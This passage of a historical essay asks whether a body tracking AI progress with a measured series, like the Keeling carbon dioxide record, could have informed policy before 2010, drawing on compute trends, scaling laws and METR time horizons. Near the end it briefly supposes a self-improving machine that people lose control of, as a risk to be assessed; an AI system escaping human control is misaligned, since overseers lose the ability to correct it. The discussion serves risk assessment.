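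These results came closer than any others in the 1990s to a measured link between computing and ability, and a good assessment would have included them. But they concern different tasks, and the person who chose them had a theory to support. Nobody could use them to say what a machine with 10 million MIPS would do. Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power, so its chess victory was little help in judging when a machine might run a company or design a computer.

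In an exchange published with the article, Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed a more basic problem. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one available to anyone. If it was the typical one, he observed mischievously, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. A host that wanted to track computing in AI would have had to decide which computers to count.

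### A 260,000-fold increase

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs a series that a host might have kept. It estimates training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs while a system learns from data, for more than 100 important systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months from 1952 to 2010. The earlier studies of this kind that the paper cites date from 2018 or later.

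Suppose that a host had begun keeping the series in 1979. With a doubling every 20 months, it would have reported in 2009 that the computing used to train AI systems had doubled 18 times in 30 years, a rise of about 260,000-fold. That same year, the chairs of the AAAI panel noted that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Carbon dioxide had risen by 9 per cent over a slightly shorter period, and scientists had asked for a possible treaty.

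The figure is rough. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010, and their paper also gives doubling times of 21.3 and 18 months, which would mean increases of about 120,000-fold and a millionfold over thirty years. They put the plausible range at 17 to 29 months. Even at the slow end, the rise would be about 5,000-fold, which would still have looked dramatic on a chart.

Moravec recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from the 1950s until around 1990, while their price fell enormously. His recollection and the reconstruction can both be right, since a few successful systems may have used longer runs or unusual machines while ordinary laboratories bought the same power for less money. But a host that surveyed laboratories in 1985 might have reported no increase in computing power. If Moravec was right that AI needed faster computers,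 slow progress was to be expected for most of that period and did not show that more computing was useless.

Few people drew that conclusion at the time. Even Moravec admitted, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), that computers had become vastly more capable in thirty years while human-level performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever. Climate scientists could estimate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide to within a factor of three, but AI researchers could not predict what the next doubling of computing power would do, even though they had already seen many.

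Without that link, the series could even have reassured people. A sceptic on the AAAI panel could have compared a 260,000-fold rise with what robots could do in 2009 and asked why anyone should fear the next doubling. A believer in Moravec's theory would have replied that machines were still below the level of a brain and that little should happen until they approached it. Both positions fitted the data, so an official could not have used the chart to choose between them.

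### Scaling laws and METR's time horizons

The link came later, and the counterfactual cannot borrow it. But its history helps to show whether a host could have found it sooner.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly they predicted the next piece of text. The error fell smoothly, by roughly 3 or 4 per cent with each doubling of computing, across a more than millionfold increase. This is a fair counterpart to the climate scientists' degrees of warming per doubling, although predicting text is not the same as doing a job. Sevilla and colleagues cite this result and similar ones, the earliest from 2017, as their reason for treating computing as a measurable stand-in for progress.

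METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, then measured ability more directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each AI system succeeded half the time. They called this the system's time horizon, and found that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

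The pace has since increased. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) put the doubling time at about four months, based on the length of tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them well.

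Specialists still have no agreed way to estimate harm from what an AI system can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, argues that tests are most useful for showing whether an ability exists and cannot measure how likely or serious the harm would be. For a cyberattack, the likelihood and severity also depend on who uses the system, what they attack and how well the target can defend itself, which benchmark scores leave out. The experts did not agree on what kind of model should combine these factors.

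Governments commissioned Bengio's report without a model of harm and more than a year before METR published its first trend in time horizons, so a measured trend in ability cannot have been necessary for government concern. They had seen a demonstration in ChatGPT instead. Before 2010, the warnings were supported by neither a measured trend nor a demonstration.

### Would a host have commissioned a series?

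The carbon dioxide record shows that such a series can begin long before governments regard its subject as a problem. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes how the chemist Charles David Keeling noticed in the 1950s that air far from cities and forests always contained about 310 parts per million of the gas. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring it continuously in Antarctica and near the summit of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The work started during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–1958, a worldwide research programme that ICSU had organised. Within a few years Keeling had found a seasonal cycle and a steady underlying rise.

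A weather agency paid for the measurements and an international scientific body provided the occasion, neither in response to public alarm. By analogy, a host of the 1970s might have asked for a modest series on machine intelligence just because scientists were curious. Michie wanted an objective basis for forecasts, and computing costs were easy to collect. The host could also have repeated his questionnaire every few years. That would have measured opinion instead of machines, but it would have shown officials whether the experts were becoming more worried.

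International bodies also helped make use of the record. Keeling spent a year in Sweden working with Bolin on how the atmosphere mixes carbon dioxide, two decades before Bolin directed the study for Villach. UNEP and WMO later helped fund Keeling.

But the record nearly ended several times, even with a government agency behind it. Budget cuts by Congress interrupted it in 1964, and Sundquist and Keeling think it would probably have stopped for good if Keeling had not fought for it. In 1965 the president's science advisers recommended that the Weather Bureau and its collaborators continue the measurements for at least several decades. Within weeks, a Weather Bureau manager was trying to hire a Swedish expert to do the work without Keeling. Later, as a condition of his funding, Keeling had to make two discoveries a year.

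Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* explains why interruptions matter. Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, originally preferred large surveys about every ten years. With so few points, it argues, people could reasonably have asked whether the rise in carbon dioxide was a random fluctuation. An assessment body that met every five years would have had the same difficulty. A series begun in 1975 would have had three points by 1985, and sceptics could have explained away any of them.

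It would also have been hard to decide what to measure. Keeling could track global carbon dioxide levels from one mountain because the gas mixes so thoroughly through the atmosphere. METR's method works because the systems it tests can try almost any task on its list. AI programs before 2010 each did one kind of thing, and Deep Blue could not have attempted most of those tasks. A host in 1985 could have recorded the best program for each task, but it would then have had separate trends for chess, vision and translation and no obvious way to combine them.

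An imperfect series can still be useful if it measures the same thing in the same way throughout. In the 1970s Keeling discovered that the nitrogen in his reference gases had affected his instruments, and he had to raise his whole carbon dioxide record by between 2.5 and 4 parts per million. The correction left the upward trend almost unchanged. A fixed set of tests for machines, with the time a person takes to complete each one, could have survived similar corrections. Researchers could have written such a set in 1975 with existing technology, although machines would at first have scored zero on many of the tests.

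On balance, a host could probably have started a series but would have struggled to keep it going. Keeling's series depended on both one unusually stubborn scientist and Wexler's agency. Moravec and Michie had some of that stubbornness, and a small permanent budget would have suited either of them.

### Would a series have changed minds?

The history of the carbon dioxide record suggests that measurements persuade people slowly. In 1965, the US president's advisers used Keeling's data to project future levels of the gas. Another twenty years passed before an international conference raised the possibility of a treaty. The US research council had the same record in 1983 and still advised governments to wait.

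A host that began measuring machine intelligence in 1975 would have had only 14 years of results by 1989, and one that began in 2000 would have had only ten by 2010. If its chart had shown computing costs, most participants would have recognised Moore's law and learned little. If it had shown performance on fixed tests, programs' steady improvement at chess but not at common sense would probably have supported the researchers who thought progress was slow.

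A series might still have encouraged some people who were already uneasy, like some of those who answered Michie's survey, to speak. If a respected record had shown computers approaching Moravec's estimate of the brain, they could have cited a number instead of an intuition. Sceptics would also have had to say what level of computing or performance would change their minds. As far as the interim report shows, nobody asked the AAAI panel that question, and the answers would have been useful to the next panel.

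The other possible benefit would have come after 2010. Training compute began to double about every six months around then, and at that pace 18 doublings take nine years. Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable jump at the start of the change, and their results are much the same whether they date it to 2010 or 2012. An organisation already keeping the record would have needed a few years to be sure of the new pace, but might well have published it before 2018. This would have meant earlier concern in the 2010s, which is outside the period in question.

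### Acting on an argument without a trend

All this assumes that governments should wait for measurements. Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had doubted the need for another assessment, rejected that assumption in *The Greenhouse Effect*, an article in *Science* (Schneider, 1989). He argued that whether the uncertainties were large enough to justify delay was a value judgement, not in itself a scientific question. Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is and how much they do not know, but they have no special authority to decide whether acting without need would be worse than waiting too long.

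Schneider was writing about climate, but his point applies to any uncertain danger. The AAAI panel's view that radical outcomes were unlikely was a scientific opinion, but its preference for shorter-term problems was also a choice about which risks deserved effort. Other people could have accepted the panel's estimate and still thought radical outcomes deserved more effort.

Engineers had also shown that an assessment could address a disaster that had no trend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. An assessment body that met that year could have tried the same with Good's argument by asking how likely people were to build a machine that could design better ones, to see its improvements continue, and to lose control of it. The experts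 would have disagreed about every probability, but they would have learned where they disagreed most.

The method suits reactors better than it suits machine intelligence. Engineers knew the parts of a reactor and broadly how they could fail, but nobody in 1975 could list the parts of a machine more intelligent than a person. Assessors would have had to multiply guesses together, and a precise-looking result might have misled officials more than a statement that the probabilities were unknown.

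Schneider's point also leaves a practical problem. Suppose a danger has probability *p* of causing damage *D*, and a precaution costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. Counting only average losses, the precaution is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *D* is greater than *C*. If *D* is the end of humanity, almost any *p* and *r* above zero satisfy this condition. The same calculation could have justified spending on precautions against runaway nanorobots, which many of the experts at the nanotechnology workshop thought physically impossible.

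A trend helps a funding body choose between such claims because it gives some basis for estimating *p*. Before 2010, Moravec's computing data offered a weak basis, and only for people who accepted his theory. Nobody had much basis for estimating *r*, since the researchers who took the danger seriously could not say which work done in 1985 or 2005 would make a future machine safer. With so little evidence, the case for an expensive treaty was poor, but a few research grants, a repeated survey and a set of fixed tests would have cost very little. A government that had considered the question could reasonably have paid for them based on Good's argument alone.
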